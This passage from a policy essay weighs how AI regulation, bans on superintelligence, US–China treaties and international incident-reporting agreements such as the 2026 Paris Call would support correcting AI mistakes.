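A leader can also keep putting caution off, because its lead will always seem a little too small to give any of it up. Proponents could answer this by saying in advance which findings would make them slow down, and for how long. Outside evaluators would then need to confirm that the company had stopped the work it promised to stop, and rivals should start to catch up. If a company announces great caution while its lead keeps growing, it probably isn't giving up much, unless its rivals have run into trouble. Anthropic's recent delay in training its next model was public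 and expensive, which meets part of this test, but the company's smaller-scale research continued.

### What hearings cannot do

Supporters of regulation can accept everything Rice says about hearings and investigative reporting. They reply that these lead to correction only if someone has a duty to disclose the problem and someone else has the power to order a change.

Amodei now accepts much of this. In 2025 he thought transparency laws were enough, but in June 2026 he called for rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Like the three main bills before Congress, his plan would let the government block dangerous models. It also includes safeguards against political favouritism, would let the government reverse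 a release, and would require companies to report safety incidents promptly.

However, fallibilism counts against some kinds of regulation. If nobody can foresee AI's problems, legislators will probably write rules for the wrong ones. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. Requirements that turn out to matter very little could account for 95% of the compliance work, while the rules may omit some of the biggest risks.

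The error-correction argument therefore gives little support to a long list of precautions fixed in law. It much better supports a duty to report surprises and a power to halt a test or release, because neither requires legislators to guess what will go wrong. Rice could accept the reporting duty and still call her approach a light touch, since reporting an accident takes far less time than redesigning a model. The power to halt is more burdensome, because officials may stop something safe, so companies should be able to appeal to a court.

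### The case for delay or a ban

If a race leaves less time for correction and encourages secrecy, people who value correction have a reason to slow it down or end it. This reason is strongest for superintelligence, because the first serious mistake might be impossible to correct.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. According to the Reason article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain traits that might lead to it. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The article's main objection, as its title suggests, is that the ban would cover AI systems people already use.

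A ban that wide could hinder error correction. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Legislators could keep most of that benefit by forbidding stronger systems while letting researchers study the existing ones.

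In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Amodei opposes a pause but also wants the law to set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Both therefore want the law to prevent one of the most dangerous steps, though they may disagree about how much research AI should be allowed to do before that point.

A stronger objection is that an American law can't bind Chinese developers. If they kept building, the first superintelligence might be built in secret, which is the outcome Rice most wants to avoid. Most supporters of a ban would therefore need a treaty.

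Aschenbrenner considers such a treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s, each superpower could safely cut its nuclear arsenal because it still had thousands of warheads, and cheating would have gained the other side little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, each side would fear that the other was cheating and would be tempted to cheat first. He would offer China a deal once America had clearly won, in which America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share AI's peaceful benefits. But until then, both countries would be racing during the most dangerous period.

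Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement that slows both countries. If he is right about China, Amodei's plan has a similar difficulty, because it seeks China's cooperation on safety while keeping the export controls that hold China back.

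These objections show that a ban by one country is a poor way to prevent hidden mistakes elsewhere, but not that racing is safe. If a faster race mostly brings forward an irreversible mistake, it makes little difference whether the country that makes it has a free press, because reporting the mistake would come too late to correct it.

### Can rivals warn each other?

Rival governments can tell each other about AI accidents without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Five months after Chernobyl, the Soviet Union, the United States and many other countries signed a convention on reporting nuclear accidents that might spread radiation across borders. The convention doesn't require them to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement would probably leave out military systems too.

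An autocracy may have selfish reasons to report an AI accident. If a Chinese agent shut down part of the American power grid by mistake, China's leaders would want Washington to know quickly that it was not an attack. In November Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help prevent that misunderstanding, even if neither government told its public about the call.

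The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is broader but has fewer of the most important participants. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of Britain, France and Japan. Bahrain, a monarchy with no legal opposition parties, also signed, so the agreement isn't limited to democracies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

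The signatories promise to share timely information about serious incidents and their precursors. Governments also promise safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers commit to being able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, when most of the known incidents of 2026 began.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA considers the agreement too weak. That criticism seems fair, because the text sets no deadline for reporting an incident and no penalty for hiding one. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The agreement could still be useful if companies keep to it, since OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins.

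Two weeks after the Paris Call, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reports he wants independent oversight to back it. One advantage of the UN is that China and the United States are both members, but both would have to give the overseers access.

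Even a binding duty to report can fail when a government doesn't want to comply. In January 2020, China's government withheld what it knew about COVID-19, although international health rules required it to report dangerous outbreaks promptly. Nuclear accidents are harder to hide because radiation sets off detectors abroad. An AI fault that stays inside a laboratory leaves no such trace, so a useful agreement would need inspectors with access to test records, or at least protection for engineers who report what those records contain.
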